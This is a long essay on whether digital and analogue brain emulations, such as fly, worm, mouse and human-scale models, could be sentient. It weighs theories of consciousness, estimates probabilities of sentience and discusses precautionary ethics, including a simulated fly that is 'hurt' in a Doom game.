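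Tononi and Koch apply integrated information theory to a computer that simulates a human brain down to its synapses. They argue that the simulated brain is virtual and so has no causal power, just as a simulated star has no gravity. In their view, the physical computer does have causal power, but its causal structure is that of its transistors. They suspect that it would break up into many tiny systems with very low Φ, partly because each digital element has few inputs and outputs.

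In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) work this out for small systems of on-off units. They use a circuit of four units, P, Q, R and S, and a basic computer of 117 units that simulates it perfectly.

| | Circuit PQRS | Computer simulating PQRS |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Output | Same | Same |
| Φ | 391.25 ibits | Less than 6 ibits |

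The Φ values come from *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which explains that ibits are a unit specific to IIT and differ from the bits of ordinary information theory. The computer has 29 times as many units but less than a sixty-fifth of the Φ. According to *Only what exists can cause* (2022), the computer as a whole has no integration and splits into the same fragments whatever it simulates, so its small Φ presumably belongs to one or more of those fragments.

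Two circuits can differ in this way even when neither is a computer. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes small coin-counting circuits that give the same outputs for the same inputs. Because their units are wired differently, one has a Φ of 21.01 ibits and another has a Φ of 3.64 ibits.

Findlay and colleagues conclude that two systems can do the same things without having the same experiences, and that this holds whatever the simulated system does. They are more cautious about brains, writing only that a computer could "possibly" simulate our neurons without replicating our experience. That caution is justified, because the system they simulated has four units and a human brain has billions of neurons. Tononi and Koch acknowledge that nobody can calculate Φ precisely for a realistic system.

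Critics object that this part of the theory may be impossible to test. Tononi and Koch accept that, for a limited number of steps, a forward-only network can reproduce the outputs of one with feedback. Both networks would give the same answers to any question about their experiences, so no experiment that relies on behavior or reports could confirm IIT's claim that only one is conscious. Tononi and Koch propose testing the theory on humans first and then extending it to harder cases, which is normal scientific practice. But integration and function change together when a person falls asleep, so human experiments can't easily show which of them matters, and the conclusion about computers depends on which one does.

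*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) argues against integrated information theory (IIT) by imagining a patient whose neurons are gradually replaced with digital copies. If the copies reduced Φ, the theory's measure of integrated information, enough to remove the patient's experience, the patient would still describe that experience as before. Supporters of IIT have to accept this. They also accept that a light sensor connected to one bit of memory has a trace of experience, which Tononi and Koch admit strongly violates our intuitions. Neither consequence refutes the theory, but anyone who rejects functionalism because it implies that a system of water pipes could have a mind should find the light sensor at least as troubling.

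### Is life necessary?

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* describes IIT as neither computational nor biological, because it ties consciousness to causal structure rather than to programs or living tissue. Other critics of functionalism think biology itself is essential.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He draws on the free energy principle, which holds that living things survive by predicting their sensations and acting to keep their bodies within safe limits. A living brain helps to keep itself alive, whereas a computer running a brain model does not, and would keep working even if the simulated animal starved. Seth considers conscious machines unlikely on present trends but more plausible if they become more like brains or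 living things. He told Nautilus that simulating a brain on today's computers is not the same as building a conscious system, but that he might be wrong.

Johannes Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, replies that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. If a machine could have them too, consciousness would depend on those properties rather than on being alive. *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* makes a related objection to Seth's use of the free energy principle. It argues that because the principle is largely about prediction, accepting it should make conscious language models seem more likely, not less.

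Bradford Saad's *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* calls the claim that experiences require biological states "the biological requirement" and considers it especially important to whether AI could be conscious. The claim is hard to test because every creature we know to be conscious is alive and has a working nervous system, so studying these creatures can't show which of the two is necessary. A faithful emulation would have the nervous system's organization without being alive, but we could learn from it only if we already had a way to tell whether it was conscious.

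### Is the brain's electrical activity necessary?

Godfrey-Smith takes the narrower view that experience depends on two features of nervous systems working together. One is the network of signals between particular cells, which most brain models reproduce. The other is large-scale electrical activity, including the rhythms recorded from the scalp. Much of this activity comes from ions crossing cell membranes in amounts too small to cause a spike.

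Some of Godfrey-Smith's evidence comes from flies. Bruno van Swinderen's group found a rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles per second in the fly brain that grew stronger when the fly seemed to attend to an object and much weaker in a sleep-like state. In a later experiment, the group showed flies two objects flickering at different rates. Flies normally attend to the larger object. When the researchers switched on a reward circuit while the fly looked at the smaller one, the fly became more likely to attend to it, and the brain's own rhythm locked to the smaller object's flicker. Godfrey-Smith also thinks that widespread electrical activity fits the character of experience, in which sights, bodily feelings and mood form a single whole.

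These experiments link the rhythms to attention but not directly to experience. Block has asked why flickering electric lights don't obviously alter our experience if such rhythms are so important, and Godfrey-Smith calls this a "good question".

Functionalists can also reply that a sufficiently detailed emulation would calculate the rhythms and their effects on neurons. Godfrey-Smith answers that a machine has to have the activity, not just model it. But if modeling the activity reproduces everything it does in the brain, a person could lose the activity itself without noticing or behaving differently. Godfrey-Smith must then either argue that perfect duplicates are impossible or adopt Schwitzgebel's claim that introspection can miss real changes.

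Block suggests that a different biological feature may matter, the way neurons constantly convert electrical signals into chemical ones and back. An emulation would only calculate the result of these conversions. Block distinguishes a role, a pattern of causes and effects, from its realizer, the physical mechanism that carries it out, and argues that consciousness may depend on the realizer.

Godfrey-Smith thinks the chemical step may exist for an ordinary engineering reason. A purely electrical nervous system could be fast, but might struggle to change its connections as the animal learns. He doesn't yet see why converting signals between electrical and chemical form should help explain conscious experience. Block's proposal is best read as a reason to doubt that emulations would be sentient, since he has not shown that sentience requires the chemistry.

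### What sharing a core would change

On most of the machines described earlier, many neurons share one core and their spikes travel as addressed packets. The table applies the main theories to a shared digital core and to an analogue chip that gives each neuron its own circuit. Several entries are inferences, because the theorists mostly write about computers in general.

| View | Many neurons on one digital core | One analogue circuit per neuron |
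|---|---|---|
| Functionalism (Chalmers) | Conscious if the pattern of cause and effect survives | Same condition |
| Searle | Running the program isn't enough | Depends on whether the circuits have the brain's causal powers |
| IIT | Nothing like the brain's experience | Possibly conscious, if the physical wiring is brain-like enough |
| Seth | Unlikely to be conscious | More brain-like, but still not alive |
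| Godfrey-Smith | Calculates large-scale activity without having it | Possibly conscious, if it has such activity and a point of view |
| Block | May lack a necessary mechanism | May still lack it, if every step is electronic |

Chalmers imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny person who does its job. These people then take over one another's jobs, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one person does everything. Chalmers thinks that the system would still have experiences if its causal organization survived, but that the person would be only a "causal facilitator" and would not have those experiences. In much the same way, a shared core on a neuromorphic chip does the work of many neurons and keeps their states in its memory.

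It isn't obvious that the organization survives. Suppose one core simulates C and D from the four-neuron circuit. It stores their voltages as numbers in memory and updates C's first, then D's. If A spikes, both numbers change by the right amounts, so from one step to the next the machine follows the circuit's rules. But halfway through a step, C has been updated and D has not, a combination that may never occur in the brain. A functionalist therefore has to compare the machine with the brain only at the end of each step. This seems reasonable to me, since a neuron's voltage also summarizes many ions that don't all move together, but a critic can fairly ask why experience should follow the programmer's time steps.

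According to IIT, the shared hardware is decisive. Neurons C and D use the same arithmetic circuit, which would have the same physical structure if the core were forecasting the weather. Similarly, a spike from A to C travels as a packet through routers that also carry spikes between unrelated neurons, so the machine has no physical link that belongs only to A and C.

To save memory, several connections on Loihi 2 can share one stored weight, and CerebroSim recreates a neuron's connections each time the neuron spikes. A functionalist could accept both methods as long as the weights never changed. But a faithful emulation has to learn, so each connection needs its own state.

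### Slowing, pausing and repeating a run

Chalmers admits that the dancing-qualia argument can't directly compare systems that run at different speeds, because a slow circuit wouldn't work inside a fast brain unless the whole brain were slowed down first. He still thinks it would be arbitrary for speed alone to change experience. If he is right, an emulation running 20 times slower than real time would take 20 seconds to go through a pain that seemed to it to last one second.

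Godfrey-Smith thinks that timing is part of what a brain does. His objection is strongest when some processes slow down relative to others. Slowing everything twentyfold preserves the order and relative timing of events, but a rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles per second would become one of 1 to 1.5. That could matter if experience required a physical rhythm at a particular speed. An ordinary digital machine would lack the rhythm at any speed, because it only stores numbers that describe the rhythm. Speed also makes little difference under IIT, because a computer that breaks up into tiny systems does so however fast it runs the emulation.

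If an operator pauses an emulation, saves its complete state and later resumes it, the emulation continues as it would have without the pause. On a functionalist view, it would not notice the gap, because its memory would contain no record of one.

A simulator can produce exactly the same spikes twice if it uses the same starting state, inputs and random numbers. Functionalism implies that both runs would involve the same kind of experience, but it doesn't settle whether they would count as one experience or two, which matters when deciding whether to repeat a painful experiment.

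In a live emulation, stopping neuron A from spiking can stop neuron C, but during playback of recorded spikes, C's spikes stay the same whatever happens to A's. The recording therefore lacks the rules that connect the neurons, so a functionalist has no reason to think it feels anything, even though its spikes exactly match those of the original run.

### Would analogue chips be different?

Integrated information theory (IIT) doesn't require living tissue for consciousness. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an artificial silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural one would be conscious in the same sense as we are. Under IIT, two machines could produce identical spikes, but only the one with brain-like physical wiring would have anything like a brain's experience.

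BrainScaleS comes closer to this than SpiNNaker because each of its neurons has its own circuit. But analogue neurons are not enough by themselves, because under IIT the wires between them could matter as much as the neurons. Many analogue chips still send spikes as digital addresses on shared wires, since a separate wire for each of a neuron's thousands of connections would take up too much space.

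Tononi and Koch also think that silent neurons can contribute to experience if they are still able to fire. An analogue brain might therefore have some experience while none of its neurons was spiking, as long as the power was on. Switching the chip off would end that experience, even if a computer had saved every voltage.

Godfrey-Smith would look for electrical activity that spreads across many neurons and influences them all. Chip designers usually try to prevent this, because stray signals between circuits cause errors. In his 2023 talk he allowed that engineers may find a way to build a system with such activity. *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation* presents him as more doubtful, arguing that artificial hardware is unlikely to reproduce the oscillations across the membranes of living cells.

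## Judging the simulations that exist: worm, fly and mammal models

Nobody has built a faithful emulation of any animal, so the sentience of existing models depends on more than whether silicon can feel. A judgement takes three questions. Is the animal itself sentient? Does the model keep the features that would make it so? Would running those features on a computer be enough? A model can inherit sentience from its animal only if all three answers are yes, so the probabilities multiply:

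p = a × m × c.

Here a is the probability that the animal is sentient, m is the probability that the model keeps the features that matter if the animal is sentient, and c is the probability that computing those features would be enough for sentience. Suppose someone puts a at 50% for a fly, m at 1% for today's fly models and c at 30%. Then p is 0.15%. For a perfect model of the same fly, m would be 100% and p would be 15%. These values are invented, but they show how much p depends on m, which is also the easiest of the three to investigate. The theories in the previous section are mainly relevant to c.

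### Are flies and worms sentient?

In 2016 the biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein argued that insects have subjective experience. The philosopher Jonathan Birch sets out their reasoning in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*. They start from the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker's theory that the midbrain, an ancient region beneath the cortex, is enough for experience in vertebrates. A part of the midbrain called the superior colliculus combines information from the senses and orients the animal towards objects. Barron and Klein say that the central complex, a structure in the middle of the insect brain, has the same function, so insects should have experience too if that function is enough for it in vertebrates.

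*Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* disputes the starting point, arguing that human experience needs the cortex and that Merker's case fails under experimental scrutiny. Merker relied on the movements of rats without a cortex and on children born with most of theirs missing. Skilful movement without a cortex is weak evidence of feeling, since the dispute is about whether an animal can act without feeling anything.

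The analogy between the colliculus and the central complex is also open to doubt. *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, which is sympathetic to insect consciousness, warns against inferring function from gross anatomy. Chimpanzees, for example, have the brain areas that humans use for speech, but they don't speak. This warning equally weakens the claim that an animal without a cortex can't feel.

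Klein and Barron now rely less on the analogy in *Phenomenal interface theory* (2025). They begin with a foraging bee, who must choose between nectar and pollen, save enough energy to get home and avoid predators. Her best choice changes with her hunger and the hive's needs, so a fixed ranking of goals would be too rigid, and adding everything into a single score may not work either. They propose that her brain puts what she senses, her body's state and what she has learned about value into one common framework, then estimates each possible action's value for several goals at once. They call the system that does this a phenomenal interface.

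Klein and Barron think the system that supports experience in insects consists of the central complex, the mushroom bodies and small groups of cells that release dopamine and related chemicals. The central complex separates the insect's own movement from movement in the world, which gives the insect a point of view. The mushroom bodies and the dopamine cells make things attractive or aversive, depending on past experience and present need. Klein and Barron explicitly assume that activity of this kind is sufficient for experience. Their theory is therefore a good guide to where to look if insects are conscious, but it can't persuade someone who doubts that they are.

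Pain researchers approach the question through behavior. Nociception is the detection of damage and the reflexes that follow, and pain is the unpleasant experience that may accompany it. In a 2022 review, Matilda Gibbons and colleagues applied eight criteria for pain to insects and found that adult flies and cockroaches met six. *Cockroaches as an Emerging Invertebrate Model in Bioscience Research* describes later experiments in which heat made hissing cockroaches lift their legs, try to escape and hiss. Gabapentin, a drug that relieves pain in vertebrates, altered these responses. *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia* reports that ants showed signs of lasting hypersensitivity, reacting to normally harmless contact and overreacting to harmful contact.

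These findings don't prove that an animal feels pain, because drugs can weaken reflexes and damaged nerves can become oversensitive even in an animal that feels nothing. Trade-offs are better evidence, because an animal that accepts some harm for a large enough reward must compare the two somewhere in its nervous system. *Honeybee Sentience* says bees make such trade-offs but treats their long grooming of wounds as a protective reflex, not proof of pain. *Towards Bioethical and Functional Standards in the Slaughter Methods of Edible Insects* adds that few studies record from the nervous system while observing behavior, so it is hard to tell reflexes from central processing.

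Flies also show signs of longer-lasting moods. According to *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, male flies deprived of mating seek out alcohol, and seeing dead flies changes how living flies perceive things.

*Insect Consciousness* points out that researchers still lack an agreed measure of experience. As a result, some papers treat it as settled that insects are conscious, while others claim that nothing is known. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which many scientists and philosophers have signed since 2024, takes the more defensible position that consciousness in insects is a realistic possibility. That position is compatible with a fairly wide range of values for *a*.

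The case for worms is weaker. *C. elegans* combines some information, since food attracts it less after it has eaten and its drives inhibit one another. But Klein and Barron think these processes run side by side, without a common framework, and would not let the worm solve a problem like the bee's. They place the worm below the line for this reason, not because it has only 302 neurons. Anyone who rejects their theory has less reason to draw the line there.

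### What the fly model keeps

Theories of consciousness emphasize different features, so a fair check has to cover several. The table compares four models described earlier on five features. "None shown" means the modellers have not demonstrated that feature.

| Feature | BAAIWorm | Berkeley fly model | Mouse cortex on Fugaku | CerebroSim (human-scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated control of action | Follows a chemical gradient | Wiring present, function untested | Midbrain absent | No specific midbrain circuit |
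| Flexible learning | None shown | None | None shown | None |
| Nociception with trade-offs | None shown | Fixed balance between tastes | No senses | None shown |
| Recurrent processing | Yes | Yes, but mostly silent in tests | Yes, wired by rule | Yes, wired at random |
| Regulation of a body | None shown | None | None | None |

The fly model does best on wiring. It includes the central complex and the mushroom bodies, with connections taken from a real fly. But Shiu and colleagues tested the model on feeding and grooming, which are weak evidence of whether its central complex works. In a living insect, the central complex subtracts the visual effect of the insect's own turns and can keep track of a heading after a landmark disappears. A model without a body makes no turns, so it can't be tested on that subtraction. Eon Systems gave the model a body, but visual input had little effect on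 the body's movements.

Recurrent processing means that signals return to the neurons that helped cause them. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme proposes that seeing becomes conscious when later stages of the visual system signal back to earlier ones. The fly's wiring is full of loops, but without background activity most of them stayed silent in the sugar test. Neither the feeding nor the grooming tests examined what the visual loops do while the fly is looking at something, which is the activity relevant to Lamme's theory.

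A fixed sum can produce the model's response to mixed tastes, which looks like a trade-off because the Ir94e neurons suppress feeding only when the sugar is weak. Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 7 mV, weak sugar adds 10 mV, strong sugar adds 14 mV, and an unpleasant taste subtracts 5 mV. When the unpleasant taste is present, the total is 5 mV with weak sugar and 9 mV with strong sugar, so the neuron responds only to strong sugar. A starving animal should tolerate a worse taste for the same sugar than a full one, but this neuron responds the same way in both. In real insects, according to Klein and Barron, cells that release dopamine and related chemicals change the output of the mushroom bodies, so that food-related cues attract an insect only when it needs food. The Berkeley model can't do this because it has no neuromodulators.

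It also lacks most of the pathway that signals bodily harm. An insect's damage sensors lie near the surface of its body, and many of their signals pass through the nerve cord. The female brain map used by Shiu and colleagues doesn't include the cord, but the male map does, so a modeller could now add more of this pathway.

The weights in the original model never change. The compressed version on Loihi 2 has a further obstacle to learning, since Wang and colleagues could share stored weights among neurons only because the model did not learn. Asis's version does learn about odours, but only from punishment that the experimenter supplies. Living flies can also learn about objects by acting on them. Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* describes flies that handled small balls thousands of times and came to prefer the stable, immobile ones, though nobody had paired the balls with a reward or a shock.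 The preference weakened when researchers silenced particular neurons in the central complex.

Regulation of the body is missing altogether, though it can be closely tied to behavior. Dolan (2026), in *Dopamine cells slow the heart during danger, new fruit fly research indicates*, reports that four dopamine cells briefly slow a fly's heart when a puff of air startles the fly, and that they also make it walk more. Walking also increased when the researchers bypassed the brain and slowed the heart directly with pulses of light. Part of the response to danger therefore seems to run from the brain to the heart and back, and a model of the brain alone leaves out the heart's role.

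Hormones pose a similar problem. McKim and colleagues (2026), in *Synaptic connectome of a neurosecretory network in the Drosophila brain*, traced the wiring through which a fly's senses influence its hormone-releasing cells. A model can copy this wiring and make the cells spike, but the spikes have no further effect unless the model also simulates the hormones and the organs that respond to them. Seth ties consciousness to keeping a body alive, so this gap would matter more to him than any other in the table.

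A supporter of Klein and Barron would also find the model badly incomplete. It has the anatomy of the proposed interface but lacks the learned values, bodily needs and correction for movement that the interface is supposed to combine. A low value of m is therefore reasonable under quite different theories, which makes it more secure than a judgement based on only one.

### Worms and mammals

In BAAIWorm, unlike the Berkeley model, the simulated worm senses the effects of its own movements. But its best behavior is following a chemical gradient, which Klein and Barron single out as something bacteria and simple worms can do with little correction for their own movement. Success at it is therefore poor evidence for the kind of control they mean. Both a and m are low, because the worm is a doubtful case and the model is only partial.

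For mammals, a is close to one. The Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness recognized consciousness in all mammals and birds in 2012, and few scientists now dispute it. The case fails because of the models.

The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku models cells in detail but has no midbrain. Someone who thinks experience depends on the cortex could say the simulation includes the right region, while Merker would say the missing midbrain is essential. They could still agree about the published run, in which the simulated cortex had no senses, body or task.

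CerebroSim covers the whole human brain but reproduces much less of its structure. An average cortical voxel in the model has as many neurons as six fly brains, and these neurons are connected to one another at random. Shuffling the weights in the Berkeley model of a single fly brain disrupted feeding, so random wiring is very unlikely to reproduce whatever circuits a real cortical voxel contains. CerebroSim also doesn't store its connections, so it couldn't retain anything it learned.

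### Why size is a poor guide

CerebroSim has more than 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly. But the features in the table depend on how neurons connect, how those connections change and what the neurons control, and making a random network larger adds none of them. The cerebellum's many neurons also seem to add little to consciousness, and if Barron and Klein are right about insects, a brain of 140,000 neurons can feel something. Consciousness may require some minimum number of neurons, but no theory discussed here puts that minimum between a fly's count and CerebroSim's.

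Scaling could still matter indirectly, through what modellers do with the extra capacity. More memory would let every connection keep its own changing weight, which learning requires. A bigger model could include the cortex, the midbrain and the loops between them, and so satisfy both sides of that dispute. Faster machines would let modellers simulate days of an animal's experience instead of seconds.

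Cheap computing also lets people run more copies of a simulation. If each simulated fly has a 0.15% chance of being sentient, the expected number of sentient flies among 10,000 is 15, the same as for 15 real flies known to be sentient. But identical copies are either all sentient or all not, so either none of them are harmed or all 10,000 are. People disagree about how much weight to give a small chance of a large harm, and better hardware will make the question more pressing even if the models don't improve.

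### Proposals for acting under uncertainty

In 2014, Anders Sandberg proposed that researchers should assume an emulated animal could have the same mental capacities as the original and treat it accordingly. A simulated mouse would then get the same consideration as a laboratory mouse, including pain relief. Researchers can follow this rule without choosing a theory of consciousness. In the formula, the rule sets m and c to one, so p equals a.

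The rule is sensible for a close copy of a mouse. For the fly model, it would turn the illustrative 0.15% into 50%, which is more than 300 times too high. Whether the rule applies therefore depends on what counts as an emulation. The Berkeley model falls short of Zanichelli and colleagues' standard, so under that standard the rule doesn't apply to it. But if any program with an animal's wiring counts, the rule covers hundreds of hobby projects.

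Birch takes a more graduated approach in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). He calls a being a sentience candidate if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and he asks for precautions in proportion to the risk. He sees emulating animal brains as one way people might create a sentient machine before they expect to. He also wants regulation to anticipate where the technology could plausibly go, as well as address what it can do now. This approach suits the fly model, which gives little cause for concern at present but lacks learning, internal states and a body, which are the obvious next improvements.

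Both proposals have drawbacks. Neuroscientists want brain models partly to run experiments that would harm a living animal. If a simulated fly needed an ethics review and a living one did not, some researchers would go back to living flies, which are much more likely to suffer. This is a real possibility in Europe, where the law on animal research protects octopuses but not insects.

Too much caution could also draw attention away from beings that deserve it more. Multiplying a tiny probability of sentience by a large number of copies can make almost any program seem like an urgent moral concern, even one that doesn't resemble an animal. A workable policy has to require some positive evidence before multiplying. Similarity to a sentient animal is reasonable evidence if it covers the features that matter, not just the number of neurons or the source of the wiring.

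### The fly that gets hurt in Doom

Alex Wormuth's Doom project is a good test because it seems to hurt an animal on purpose. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) describes the pulse that two dopamine neurons receive after each injury as a way of punishing mistakes. In the post that Gizmodo quoted, Wormuth used the more neutral word "reinforcement".

The animal is a fly, so a is the same as before. The model does worse than the game suggests. In a living fly, a harmful event excites damage sensors, and the signal passes through many circuits before it affects what the fly learns. Wormuth's program bypasses these sensors and circuits and activates the teaching signal directly. The pulse doesn't slow a heart, release a hormone or make a hungry fly more willing to take risks, and it has had little success even as a teaching signal.

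The game labels the event as damage, but Wormuth could trigger the same pulse when the character picks up a medical kit, and the neurons would respond in the same way. Qubit's *Hát persze, hogy már rá is csatlakoztatták egy muslica agyát a Doomra* (2026) describes another of Wormuth's projects, in which a simulated fly trades bitcoin. A profit activates 15 reward neurons, and a loss activates two neurons that handle unpleasant stimuli. If the Doom fly suffers when a monster shoots it, the trading fly presumably suffers when it loses money. The important thing is how these neurons affect the rest of the brain, and in both projects they seem to have very few of the effects they have in a real fly.

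Patrick Mineault concluded about the whole wave of demonstrations that "virtual fly brains are not conscious". He was answering worried readers, including one who had suggested on Reddit that the simulations amounted to torture. He then listed properties of synapses and cells that a connectome leaves out. Qubit also says that no conscious being suffers in these projects, because a connectome is a map, not a recording of a working brain.

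Their conclusion is very probably right, but they state it more firmly than these reasons justify. Missing parameters show that the model differs from a fly, but a system that differs from a fly could in principle still feel something. The stronger argument is that the features most theories link to feeling are absent from the model or don't work.

The closest thing to published dissent is a mild objection in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (Webb, 2026). Webb feels "moral queasiness" about the games, though he thinks the connectome is unlikely to be sentient and doesn't want the experiments to stop. He regards sentience as a matter of degree, and suspects that a wiring pattern captures something essential about the animal it came from. He worries mainly that people who get used to treating a fly's connectome as a joke may do the same with a cat's, or with future software that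 can feel. According to Gizmodo's *Could this AI simulated brain lead to human mind uploading?*, Eon Systems believes that a perfect simulation of a human brain would be conscious, but that claim doesn't extend to today's fly simulation.

Under a strict reading of Sandberg's rule, Wormuth would have to stop stimulating the Doom fly or find a painless substitute. Proportionate caution would require less. He could limit the number of pulses to what the experiment needs and stop running a version that has failed its learning tests, and he would lose almost nothing by doing so. A successor would deserve closer attention if it received signals from simulated damage sensors, learned to avoid their source in new surroundings, and accepted more damage when it was hungry. Then m would no longer be close to zero, and the developer could not justify the stimulation just by saying that it is only a game.
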